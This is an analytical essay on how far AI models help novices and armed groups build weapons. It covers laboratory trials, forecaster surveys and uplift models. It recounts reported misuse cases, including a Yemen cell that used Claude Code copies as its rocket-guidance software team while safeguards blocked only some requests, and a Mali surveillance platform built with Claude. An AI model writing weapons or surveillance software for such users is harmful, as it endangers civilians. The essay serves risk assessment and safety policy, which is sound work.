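The Active Site trial measured how much mid-2025 models helped beginners, and those models are far behind the ones available in late 2026. Some participants got access to GPT-5, but only in the last weeks of the trial. In April 2026, SecureBio tested early versions of its successor, GPT-5.5, and they outscored every human expert on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge. Their results on longer tasks, which required taking actions as well as answering questions, were strong but less conclusive. OpenAI has since moved on to the GPT-6 series.

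Newer models are still uneven at the judgment laboratory work requires. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, took 20 real decisions from laboratory records and asked AI agents what experiment to run next. The agents interpreted earlier results well, but the two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41 percent of the criteria for a good decision. One-sentence hints showed that the models often had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it. Novices usually couldn't give such hints, so they may get less out of these models than experts, who could. The scores measure agreement with one laboratory's decisions, which may not always have been the only sensible choices.

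There is also some doubt about Rodriguez and colleagues' claim that newer models have overcome one particular weakness. According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a piece of DNA from start to finish. Both findings may be right, because choosing from supplied materials is easier than designing something from scratch.

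Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, the journalist Peter Hall describes a survey-based report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. These researchers already have the hand skills a beginner lacks. Experiments also take time that advice can't shorten, since cells need time to grow.

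Only a new trial could show how much more late-2026 models help beginners, and no comparable laboratory trial using them seems to have appeared by early December. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site trial, explains some of the reasons in a post for METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti thinks finding people who can organise such a study is a bigger obstacle than money, and he proposes running one about every six months.

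Righetti also warns that a trial may underestimate how much a model can help people outside it. Active Site's participants had four hours of training in using LLMs, but a determined person could spend months learning to use one well, or wait for others to build better tools around it. Other features of the trial push the estimate up. Active Site provided the equipment, the materials and models with their filters off, all of which an attacker would have to obtain before an LLM's advice on the laboratory work was any use. Its participants also had no reason to hide what they were doing, as an attacker would.

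## AI used in place of engineers

The novices in the Active Site trial used an LLM for instruction, and had to carry out its advice with their own hands. An LLM can also do part of a job itself, which is substitution, and then nobody on the project has to learn that part. For example, someone who needs to send a letter in French could ask an LLM to explain the grammar, but they would then have to study for months. If they asked it to write the letter instead, they could send it the same afternoon.

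Software is the clearest case of substitution, because a program runs the same way whether or not its owner understands it. If an LLM writes a program, the owner only has to run it, whereas someone who gets soldering instructions from an LLM still has to do the soldering. The owner still needs some skill to describe what the program should do, give correct facts about the machine it will control, and notice when something is wrong, which is hard for someone who doesn't understand the program.

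Ready-made products can also replace skill, as the Islamic State's consumer drones did, but they do only what their makers designed them to do. A coding agent (an LLM that can write, run and correct programs with little supervision) can produce software for one group's unusual equipment and change it when the equipment or the enemy changes, which until recently required an engineer.

Using AI in place of software engineers matters only for weapons that need custom software. Afghan bomb-makers had no software engineers to replace, and the Islamic State's drone crews could mostly manage with the software supplied with their drones. Guided rockets and missiles, however, need software suited to the particular vehicle.

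### The cell in northern Yemen

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the best-documented attempt to replace weapons engineers with an LLM. A cell in northern Yemen had three weapons programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. The cell used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in place of human software engineers to develop the software that steers a vehicle in flight and keeps it stable.

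The cell's members ran several copies of Claude at once, dividing the work as the head of a small engineering team might. One copy wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. The members had to combine the results themselves, which a practised human team could have done for them. A reviewer that is a copy of the same model may also miss the same mistakes. Claude's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the cell's requests.

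The cell then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, since within hours the members asked Claude to help them work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon and reports no test of the ballistic missile or the glide vehicle.

A single failed test is weak evidence about the quality of the software. A rocket can fail for mechanical reasons, and experienced teams have early failures too, as the American weapons designers at Livermore did with their first two tests. The questions the cell asked Claude afterwards are more informative, because a later success would have suggested that Claude's answers had helped, but nobody has reported one. We also don't know whether Claude's explanation of the failure was right, or whether the cell had recorded enough about the flight for anyone to explain it well.

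### How far to trust the account

Anthropic did not say who the users were. The Houthis control northern Yemen, and The New York Times inferred from the context that they were responsible (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). *AI Is Reshaping the Yemen Battlefield*, an analysis from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, notes, however, that the company did not directly attribute the work to the Houthis.

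Hazam al-Assad, a member of the Houthi movement's political bureau, dismissed the story. He called it "unreasonable and illogical" that the Houthis would rely on open sources to develop weapons, and said their forces already had modern and diverse production capabilities (El Deeb, 2026, *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI*, Associated Press). He was denying that the Houthis would need such help, which doesn't settle whether somebody in their territory used Claude. His denial also only partly addresses Anthropic's description, because relying on open sources suggests reading what others have published, whereas the cell was getting new software written for its own rocket. A movement with good factories could still be short of programmers. Al-Assad also had a reason to present Houthi weapons as the work of the movement's own experts.

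Anthropic could not see the cell's launch site, so what it knows about the test depends on what the users typed in their conversations with Claude. The company acknowledges that its view of the wider programme was "limited", so it may not know whether the cell had programmers who never used Claude, or whether it also used other LLMs. Nobody outside the company has published the conversations, and the news stories mostly repeat its account.

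Anthropic has reasons both to publicize such cases and to play them down. The report shows customers and governments that the company can detect misuse, and a dramatic case suggests that its product is powerful. But Anthropic was also admitting that its safeguards had let through some work on missiles, and few companies would invent such a failure. A bigger problem is that Anthropic, by its own account, picked the most notable and novel cases, so they don't show how common such attempts are, or how many people tried the same thing and made no progress.

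### What the cell already had

Anthropic writes that the four groups it caught developing weapons, including the Yemen cell, already had hardware expertise and access to the hardware. Another of the four was a team of freelancers in Russia who were writing software for a drone swarm and seem to have had ties to a university with a federal research centre. Anthropic says much less about the Yemen cell's surroundings, but we can infer some of them from the test.

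| Input | Evidence that the cell had it | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Claude Code took the place of software engineers | Wrote and reviewed code |
| Rocket hardware | Anthropic says the cell had access, and it fired a rocket | None reported |
| A place to test | It carried out a launch | Simulated flights |
| Earlier experience | Anthropic says it already knew its hardware | Research and help with faults |
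| Money and organisation | It was running three programmes at once | None reported |

The area also had an arms industry. The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains* describes the Houthis as increasingly assembling and manufacturing weapons inside Yemen, with a supply network across the Indian Ocean and beyond. If the cell belonged to the movement or worked for it, it could probably draw on workshops and materials that a lone attacker would lack. This is a guess based on the location, since Anthropic's account doesn't mention a workshop.

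By writing the code, Claude did the work itself. The cell's members didn't have to study the code and then do the work, as they would have with a manual. With a better library of manuals, they would still have needed someone to write the program. The case therefore doesn't support the view that information is the limit, even though code is written down and Claude supplied it.

The case fits the practice answer better, but it is also evidence against that answer. Software engineers get their skill from years of work, and a cell that had such people would have had less reason to manage a team of LLMs. Ouagrham-Gormley and others would expect this, but they would also expect the missing skill to come from skilled people, as it did when the designers travelled to Stepnogorsk, and the cell tried to get it from LLMs instead. Ouagrham-Gormley's warning that a beginner can't tell when a chatbot is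 wrong still applies, since somebody has to notice that a program is faulty, and the cell may have discovered faults only when the rocket flew.

We can't be sure that the cell was short of engineers. Naharnet's *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used AI to seek guided weapons* (2026) says that the software would otherwise have taken a team of engineers, and AGSI says that the cell used Claude to fill specific gaps in its expertise. Both rely on Anthropic's report, so they don't add independent evidence. Even programmers who could do the work themselves use coding agents because they are quick and cheap.

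Claude did not supply the parts or organisation that the rest of the project depended on. The cell's steering software would have been useless without a rocket. The case therefore fits best with the view that makers need all their inputs at once. The cell seems to have had most of them and to have used an LLM for one that was scarce or slow.

### How much time an engineer's replacement saves

The value of writing software faster depends on how long the rest of the work takes. Suppose a rocket programme spends four weeks revising its software after each test and then six weeks building and preparing the next rocket. Each round takes ten weeks, so the programme completes about five a year. If a coding agent cuts the software work to one week, a round takes seven weeks and the programme completes about seven a year. Even if the software work took no time, it would complete fewer than nine. If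 the team can revise the software while it builds the next rocket, a round takes six weeks with or without the agent.

A team in which nobody can write the software would never start its first round of development, but an AI agent could make a slow programme possible. Substituting AI for engineers should therefore help most where a group lacks only one kind of specialist.

In *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), Anthropic also tested how well LLMs write weapons software without a human partner. The LLMs wrote flight software for a simulated small drone and had a fixed number of attempts to revise it after seeing the result of each simulated flight. Stronger models generally did better and managed many of the easier tasks, but every model largely failed in the hardest settings.

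The researchers think these scores understate what a determined person could achieve, because the LLMs had no internet access and no human to study the results or run real tests. That is a fair point about the software, but the tests leave out the slow work of testing hardware. A simulated drone can crash repeatedly without using up hardware, while every failed launch uses up a rocket. The researchers themselves say that "nothing substitutes for testing in hardware" for weapons that have to work reliably on a battlefield, and that access to materials and manufacturing equipment will remain an important constraint for now. They did not measure uplift directly.

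They also write that real actors are already "successfully using models for this kind of work". This is true if success means getting usable code. In Yemen, the only field test Anthropic knows about seems to have failed. In the Russian case, Anthropic describes tests in simulation and code loaded onto real circuit boards, but no flight.

### Work that is all software

AI seems to have replaced engineers to a greater extent where nothing physical had to be built. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a single subscriber who used Claude as the engineering workforce for a surveillance platform. Anthropic believes the subscriber is a consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service. The platform went into use and monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards across all three of Mali's mobile operators. In another case, two people whom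 Anthropic described as undergraduates in China used groups of AI agents against about fifty organisations and took citizen records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

Both projects got further than the Yemen rocket, as we would expect if hardware is what slows weapons work down. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic chose the cases and the people had very different resources. The consultant in Mali, for instance, had state backing, which presumably helped him get access to the phone networks. Without that access, the same platform would have been useless.

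LLMs can also replace some office workers, which bears on the view that organisation is the limiting factor. Anthropic found that a man who called himself a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau had Claude do work a clerk would otherwise have done, such as comparing prices and merging spreadsheets. A user in China had it draft a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes, then criticise each draft in the role of a hostile expert. Some of what analysts call organisation is paperwork of this kind, which an LLM can do quickly, but the buyer still needs money and a supplier who will deliver.

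### After the ban

After a company closes an account, a user who had AI write software still has the program but, unlike someone who learned to write software, may lack the skill to change it. By the time Anthropic banned the Yemen cell, its members had built simulation tools that worked offline without Claude. The surveillance platform in Mali also survived the ban on its builder's account because it ran on local models.

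Software goes out of date, as the instructions for Ukraine's drones did, so the Yemen cell's tools will lose value unless somebody can update them. Its members may have learned enough to do this themselves, or they could use another LLM. Some LLMs are "open-weights", meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own computers, and a company can't withdraw copies that people already have. In Anthropic's simulated tests, Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weights model, did much worse than the best Claude models but could do some of the simpler tasks.

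## From the historical record to estimates of AI uplift

A company deciding whether to release an AI model needs to know how much the model would raise an attacker's chance of success. The history of roadside bombs and drones can't supply that number, because the makers had different tools and aims. But it does show that they needed several inputs at once. With a rule for how those inputs combine, we can roughly estimate how much the overall result would improve with better help on one of them.

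### Stages and scarce inputs

Suppose an attempt has to pass through k stages, such as making a workable plan, finding the materials and doing the manual work. If pᵢ is the chance of passing stage i for someone who has passed all the earlier ones, the chance of overall success is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

A probability cannot exceed 1, so perfecting stage i multiplies P by at most 1/pᵢ. Perfect help with a stage can raise P by at most 11 percent for people who already pass it nine times in ten, but up to tenfold for people who pass it one time in ten. Gains at different stages also multiply, so doubling the chance of passing each of two stages raises P fourfold, and modest help at each stage can greatly raise the chance of completing a long project.

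This formula suits a single attempt. For a group that makes weapons month after month, the scarcest input may instead set the limit on output, so that improving any other input adds nothing. Coalition troops in Afghanistan seized much of the insurgents' fertiliser without sharply reducing the number of bombs, as we would expect if another input was scarcer. Hall describes scientists who use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory, which is also consistent with this limit, since writing faster doesn't make an experiment finish sooner.

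An estimate of AI uplift can depend more on the choice of model than on the measurement. If an LLM raises the chance of a workable plan from 50 to 100 percent, the chance of success doubles in the stage model, but output may not change in the scarcest-input model. Most real projects probably fall between the two, because people can often make up for a shortage of one input by using more of another.

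### A worked example

The DNA task in the Active Site trial is a rare case where researchers counted how many people passed each stage. The table uses the recount by Rodriguez and colleagues for the 77 people who could use LLMs.

| Stage | People who passed | Chance of passing | Largest gain from perfecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 of 77 | 78% | 1.3-fold |
| Used the right materials | 33 of 60 | 55% | 1.8-fold |
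| Also used the right method | 29 of 33 | 88% | 1.1-fold |
| Completed the manual work | 12 of 29 | 41% | 2.4-fold |

An LLM can advise on both materials and method, so we can treat them as one stage, which 29 of 60 people passed. Perfect advice would raise the number who finish by a factor of at most 60/29, or about 2.1, from 12 people to about 25. Perfect hand skill would raise it by a factor of at most 29/12, or about 2.4, from 12 people to 29.

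These figures are so close that a small change of definition reverses their order. Seventeen people never requested materials. If good advice would also have got them started, the limit for advice rises to 77/29, about 2.7-fold, and advice becomes the tighter bottleneck. Nobody knows how many of the 17 lacked advice and how many had left the trial or were busy with other tasks. The people doing this task lacked skill and knowledge to about the same degree, whereas Romero-Severson and colleagues began their pilot at Los Alamos from the premise that an untrained person often lacks skill rather than knowledge.

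The gains in the table are also relative to what people achieved with mid-2025 LLMs, not with the internet. The internet group did slightly better than the LLM group at this task, so perfect advice would have given the LLM group an uplift of only about 1.75-fold over the internet group.

### Stages that depend on one another

The 2.1-fold figure assumes that the 31 people with unworkable plans would have done the manual work as well as the 29 with workable ones. If they had succeeded half as often, about six more people would have finished, and the gain would have been 1.5-fold. This seems likely if careful people tend to be better at both planning and manual work. If all 31 had succeeded, the gain would have been 3.6-fold, so 2.1 is not a strict upper limit. The figure for hand skill is more reliable because the 29 people it covers had already passed every earlier stage.

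An invented example shows how misleading average rates can be. Half of a population passes each of two stages 90 percent of the time, and the other half passes each 10 percent of the time. Overall, 41 percent succeed at both stages, nearly all of them from the able half. Perfecting one stage raises this only to 50 percent, about a 1.2-fold gain, because the able half hardly needed the help and most of the others still fail at the other stage. Multiplying the average rates, which are 50 percent for each stage, would instead give an overall success rate of 25 percent and wrongly imply that perfecting either stage would double it.

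Something similar happened in the trial. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the chance of completing all three core tasks as the product of the chances for each. Multiplying the three success rates gives 2.0 percent for the LLM group and 1.2 percent for the internet group. That would be two or three people in total, but nine completed all three tasks.

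The rules of the trial explain part of the gap. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, so multiplying those two rates counts the cell work twice. Leaving out the cell-growing rate raises the expected total to about four. The rest of the gap suggests that the same people tended to do well at different tasks. In the internet group, five of the nine people who produced the virus had also assembled the DNA, compared with 18 percent of the whole group. Dropouts also make the tasks look more closely linked, because the analysis counted them as failing every task they had not finished.

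Hong and colleagues took some of this into account. When they planned the trial, they assumed a correlation of 0.40 between growing cells and producing the virus, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This raised the share of the internet group they expected to finish from about 13 percent to nearly 19 percent. Afterwards, statistical models that allowed for differences in individual skill predicted the results better than models that treated everyone as equally able.

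A risk estimate that multiplies average rates can therefore understate the chance that somebody succeeds, because a few able people may pass every stage. It can also overstate how much everyone else would gain from better advice.

### The kind of attacker

Help with planning benefits some people more than others. The percentages below are invented to illustrate how the same perfect advice affects three kinds of attacker.

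| Attacker | Workable plan | Enough skill | Materials and secrecy | Success now | Success with perfect advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.6% | 2% |
| Trained person working alone | 80% | 70% | 20% | 11% | 14% |
| Organised group with suppliers | 90% | 80% | 80% | 58% | 64% |

The novice's chance of success more than triples, while the organised group's rises by about a tenth. But the group gains more than six percentage points, and the novice less than one and a half. An AI company that looks only at ratios will worry most about novices, who are still very likely to fail. A government facing a capable armed group might reasonably care more about the group's larger gain in percentage points.

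The table is also based on the assumption that everyone gets equally good advice, which may be wrong. As Hong and colleagues point out, experts can recognise a bad answer and ask more precise questions, so the same LLM may be more useful to them. A group may also lack only one specialist, as the rocket-makers in Yemen perhaps did. Without AI, its chance of completing the stage that needs that specialist could be close to zero. An LLM that did the specialist's job would then raise the group's overall chance of success far more than in the bottom row.

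### What to measure, and against what

Different measures from one trial can give quite different impressions of the same LLMs. Hong and colleagues report all of these results:

| Measure | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Grew cells successfully | 55% | 69% |
| Reached the halfway mark in measuring RNA | 9% | 18% |
| Median time to grow cells | 45 days | 31 days |
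| Median attempts needed to measure liquids accurately | 8 | 5 |

Depending on the row they chose, someone could use this table to report that success fell by about a fifth or that it doubled. Neither result is statistically significant, but even with far more participants the rows would measure different things. Saving two weeks doesn't change the success rate if everyone eventually finishes, but it could matter a great deal to plotters whom the police might discover at any time, as happened to the group planning a large bomb in Britain in 2004.

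A trial like this doesn't measure how many people try. If AI doubled each person's chance of success from 1 to 2 percent and also raised the number of people trying from 10 to 30, the expected number of successes would rise sixfold, from 0.1 to 0.6. The trial could detect only the doubling, because its organisers recruited the participants and paid them to attend. But easier access doesn't always lead more people to try. In Britain, the number of terrorist offenders did not rise much as more of them learned online.

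The internet group in Active Site's trial had YouTube but no teacher, so the trial didn't measure what an LLM would add for someone who has a teacher.

The baseline for comparison also changes over time. Suppose that ten successive models each make novices 20 percent more successful than the model before. If a company compares each new model with what is already available, it finds a 1.2-fold uplift each time, but by the tenth model novices do about six times as well as they did with no AI. A fixed comparison group without AI would reveal the whole rise, but it would be a poor guide to what one more release adds when anyone can already download a model nearly as good. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who run such studies. They describe solutions including shared libraries of standard tasks, which would at least let researchers compare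 models from different years on the same work.

### What forecasters made of the trial

Even a perfect measurement of laboratory success would not show how likely a disaster is. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 77 people to judge how the two are related. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the panel as 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

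All three groups overestimated the novices' success rates. The median virologist predicted that 30 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the LLM group would complete the core tasks, while the superforecasters predicted 8 and 16 percent. The virologists were furthest from the real success rates, but they expected a smaller uplift than the superforecasters did, about 1.3-fold compared with twofold. Perhaps people who do such work every day forget how hard it is to start, although a sample of 17 virologists is too small to be confident of this.

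The panel also gave a median estimate of 0.3 percent for the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. This figure covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so it is not an estimate of terrorism alone. Estimates varied widely, with a quarter of the panel at 0.005 percent or less and another quarter at 1 percent or more.

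Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median estimate among all 65 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters how they would estimate the outbreak risk if a 2026 repeat of the trial found that 25 percent of the LLM group completed the core tasks, compared with 5 percent of the internet group. With this fivefold uplift, the median estimate rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent, which the researchers describe as roughly a doubling.

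The stage model suggests one reason why the risk might rise by less than the uplift. If novices account for a quarter of the risk and their part grows fivefold while the rest stays the same, the total doubles (0.25 × 5 + 0.75 = 2). The forecasters may also have thought that many novices would still fail at stages the trial left out, such as obtaining materials. Their answers don't show which explanation they had in mind, or whether they thought the uplift itself would double the risk. A forecaster who hears that novices did five times as well with LLMs would probably conclude that AI had become better at biology generally and was therefore also helping experts.

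An earlier survey by the institute makes these estimates look less stable. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that killed 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. That estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI reached certain levels of ability, one of which was matching a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. So the experts raised their estimate fivefold because of a test score, while the later panel little more than doubled its estimate for a fivefold improvement in laboratory work, which ought to be stronger evidence.

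The two surveys had different panels and asked somewhat different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* says that 59 percent of the earlier survey's experts had a background in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, whereas the later median includes forecasts from many superforecasters without that background. The later panel had also just seen that LLMs with excellent test scores did little to help novices, which may have made it more cautious. Still, both sets of forecasts are informed guesses about an event that nobody has enough data to estimate, and they are mainly useful for showing how a group changes its mind when it sees new evidence.

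The forecasters expected progress to be slow. After seeing the results, they predicted that 7 percent of an LLM group would complete the core tasks if the study were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. They made these predictions before the late-2026 models existed, and Parry and colleagues note that AI test scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected.

### A proposal for thresholds

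If people can't agree on the final risk, they can at least decide in advance what result would count as too much uplift. In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues proposed a way to do this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company would first specify who the participants are, including their minimum and maximum level of training, and which weapons and stages the study covers. It would then compare plans participants wrote using the model with plans they wrote using ordinary internet search. Experts would grade both without knowing which was which.

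Under the main rule, uplift is "material" if the difference on at least one of the experts' scores is statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale. To guard against a chance result, both conditions have to hold for people who used the model from the start and for people who used it to revise a plan they had already written. In a study with 527 participants, only the radiological plans met the rule. After Amazon retrained the model and updated its filters, it no longer exceeded the threshold in a second test.

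The experts graded each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded, which gives the chances that the stage formula multiplies. But the rule doesn't use the formula. It treats a rise from 5 to 15 percent at one stage the same as a rise from 80 to 90 percent, although the first would triple overall success and the second would increase it by about an eighth. It could also miss improvements spread over several stages. If a model raised each of five stages from 50 to 59 percent, overall success would more than double, from 3.1 to 7.1 percent, but no stage's score would rise by ten points. The rule would also count a ten-point gain at a stage that was not the bottleneck, which would change nothing under the scarcest-input model.

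A further criterion is whether the plans are reliable enough, with thresholds taken from the history of real plots. Chemical plotters who apparently intended to release an agent went on to use one in about 55 percent of cases, so the experts would have to give the chemical plans an average chance of working of at least 55 percent. The threshold for radiological plans is 7 percent, because only three of 42 plots led to use. This seems the wrong way round, because plans have to be better for the types of weapon that attackers have managed to use more often. Radiological plans with a 10 percent chance of working would meet the criterion, but chemical plans with a 50 percent chance would not. The criterion also compares experts' opinions of plans on paper with the results of real plots, some of which the police stopped.

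The threshold for biological attacks that cause mass casualties is based on even less historical evidence. None of the 89 biological plots caused 100 or more casualties, so Gupta and colleagues used the four that caused ten or more and set the threshold at 4 percent. That is not unreasonable, because with a true rate of about 3 percent, 89 attempts could still include none that caused 100 or more casualties, but the record contains too few attacks to set a precise threshold. Gupta and colleagues expect that researchers will have to adjust the scores and thresholds as models improve, and nobody carried out any of the plans.

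The proposal's main advantage is that a company has to state its criteria before it sees the results, so it can't choose whichever row of a table makes its model look safest.

### What a trial can settle

Luca Righetti's METR post on the Active Site trial argues that trials are needed because written tests no longer rule much out. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, yet novices with access to o3 and similar models did not complete the trial's core tasks more often than novices with only the internet. Righetti thinks the internet-only group's success rate is one of the trial's most useful results, because experts had disagreed for years about what novices could do on their own. Later trials can now measure any increase against that rate.

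The trial tested only whether AI lets a novice do laboratory work they otherwise could not. Righetti thinks studies of expert teams working on new designs will be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and their results cannot be judged against an established procedure. Trials in other fields can test whether the same pattern appears there, though they will not replace those studies. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a hacking trial, commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute, that gave cybersecurity challenges to 157 participants below expert level. Hacking involves little manual work, so a trial of it can come closer to the real activity than one in which participants only write plans.

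Righetti's proposal of a trial every six months depends on being able to undo a release. If a trial finds a problem in a model that a company runs on its own computers, the company can strengthen the safeguards. It can't do so for an open-weights model that people have already downloaded, so the evidence on those models would have to come before release. Righetti also urges companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because reliable filters probably take months to develop.

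### Learning from failure

Insurgents get more chances to learn than someone attempting a mass-casualty weapon. Insurgents in Afghanistan planted tens of thousands of bombs, and they could often see soon afterward whether one had worked. They could replace a failed design the next week. They had plenty of opportunity to learn, whether or not Johnson's curve measures learning. Someone attempting a biological weapon in secret might get a handful of attempts, with long waits between them and no safe way to find out why one had failed.

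The same difference exists in ordinary science. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) observes that AI has made rapid progress on mathematical problems where a computer can check each proposed answer almost immediately and at negligible cost. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. This is a reason to think that we would overestimate what a hidden group could do with a complicated weapon if we judged by insurgents' success with simple ones, even if both groups had excellent instructions.

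But having few attempts also makes good advice more valuable. Suppose an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success and AI doubles it to 20 percent. Someone who can try only once becomes twice as likely to succeed. For someone with ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 65 percent to 89 percent, only about 1.4 times as high. Insurgents could try repeatedly and learn from their mistakes, so documents and advice may have mattered less to them than they would to an attacker with one chance. The historical record could then understate the importance of instructions for mass-casualty weapons.

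Such an attacker may also need only one success, whereas an insurgent campaign needs repeated successes. If 100 people each made an independent attempt with a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63 percent. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, though. If they all require the same material and nobody can obtain it, more attempts don't make a success more likely.

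AI might also reduce the need for repeated attempts by helping people learn more from each one, as Rashid Rauf's advice did for the leader of the London bombers.

Current models seem to learn from results. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) describes a test in which LLMs repeatedly chose which genes to examine next in an experiment. All of them chose worse when the researchers hid which earlier choices had succeeded, so they must have been using that information. A system the researchers trained specifically for this task used this information better.

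Models are weaker at choosing experiments that would reveal the cause of a problem. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tested how well AI agents design experiments in simulations of real laboratories, and the best model averaged less than 50 points out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5's most common experimental error was accepting an explanation without running a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives. A beginner who trusted such an explanation might spend weeks correcting the wrong fault.

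LLMs also can't produce the results they interpret. In the laboratory decisions that Reilly and colleagues studied, GPT-6 Astra typically took five minutes to choose the next experiment, but somebody still had to carry it out. The Active Site trial made getting results unusually easy, because participants who sent in DNA they had assembled got its sequence back within 24 hours. In this respect they were more like an insurgent who sees the result of each bomb than like someone working in secret, who would have to find another way to learn what had gone wrong.
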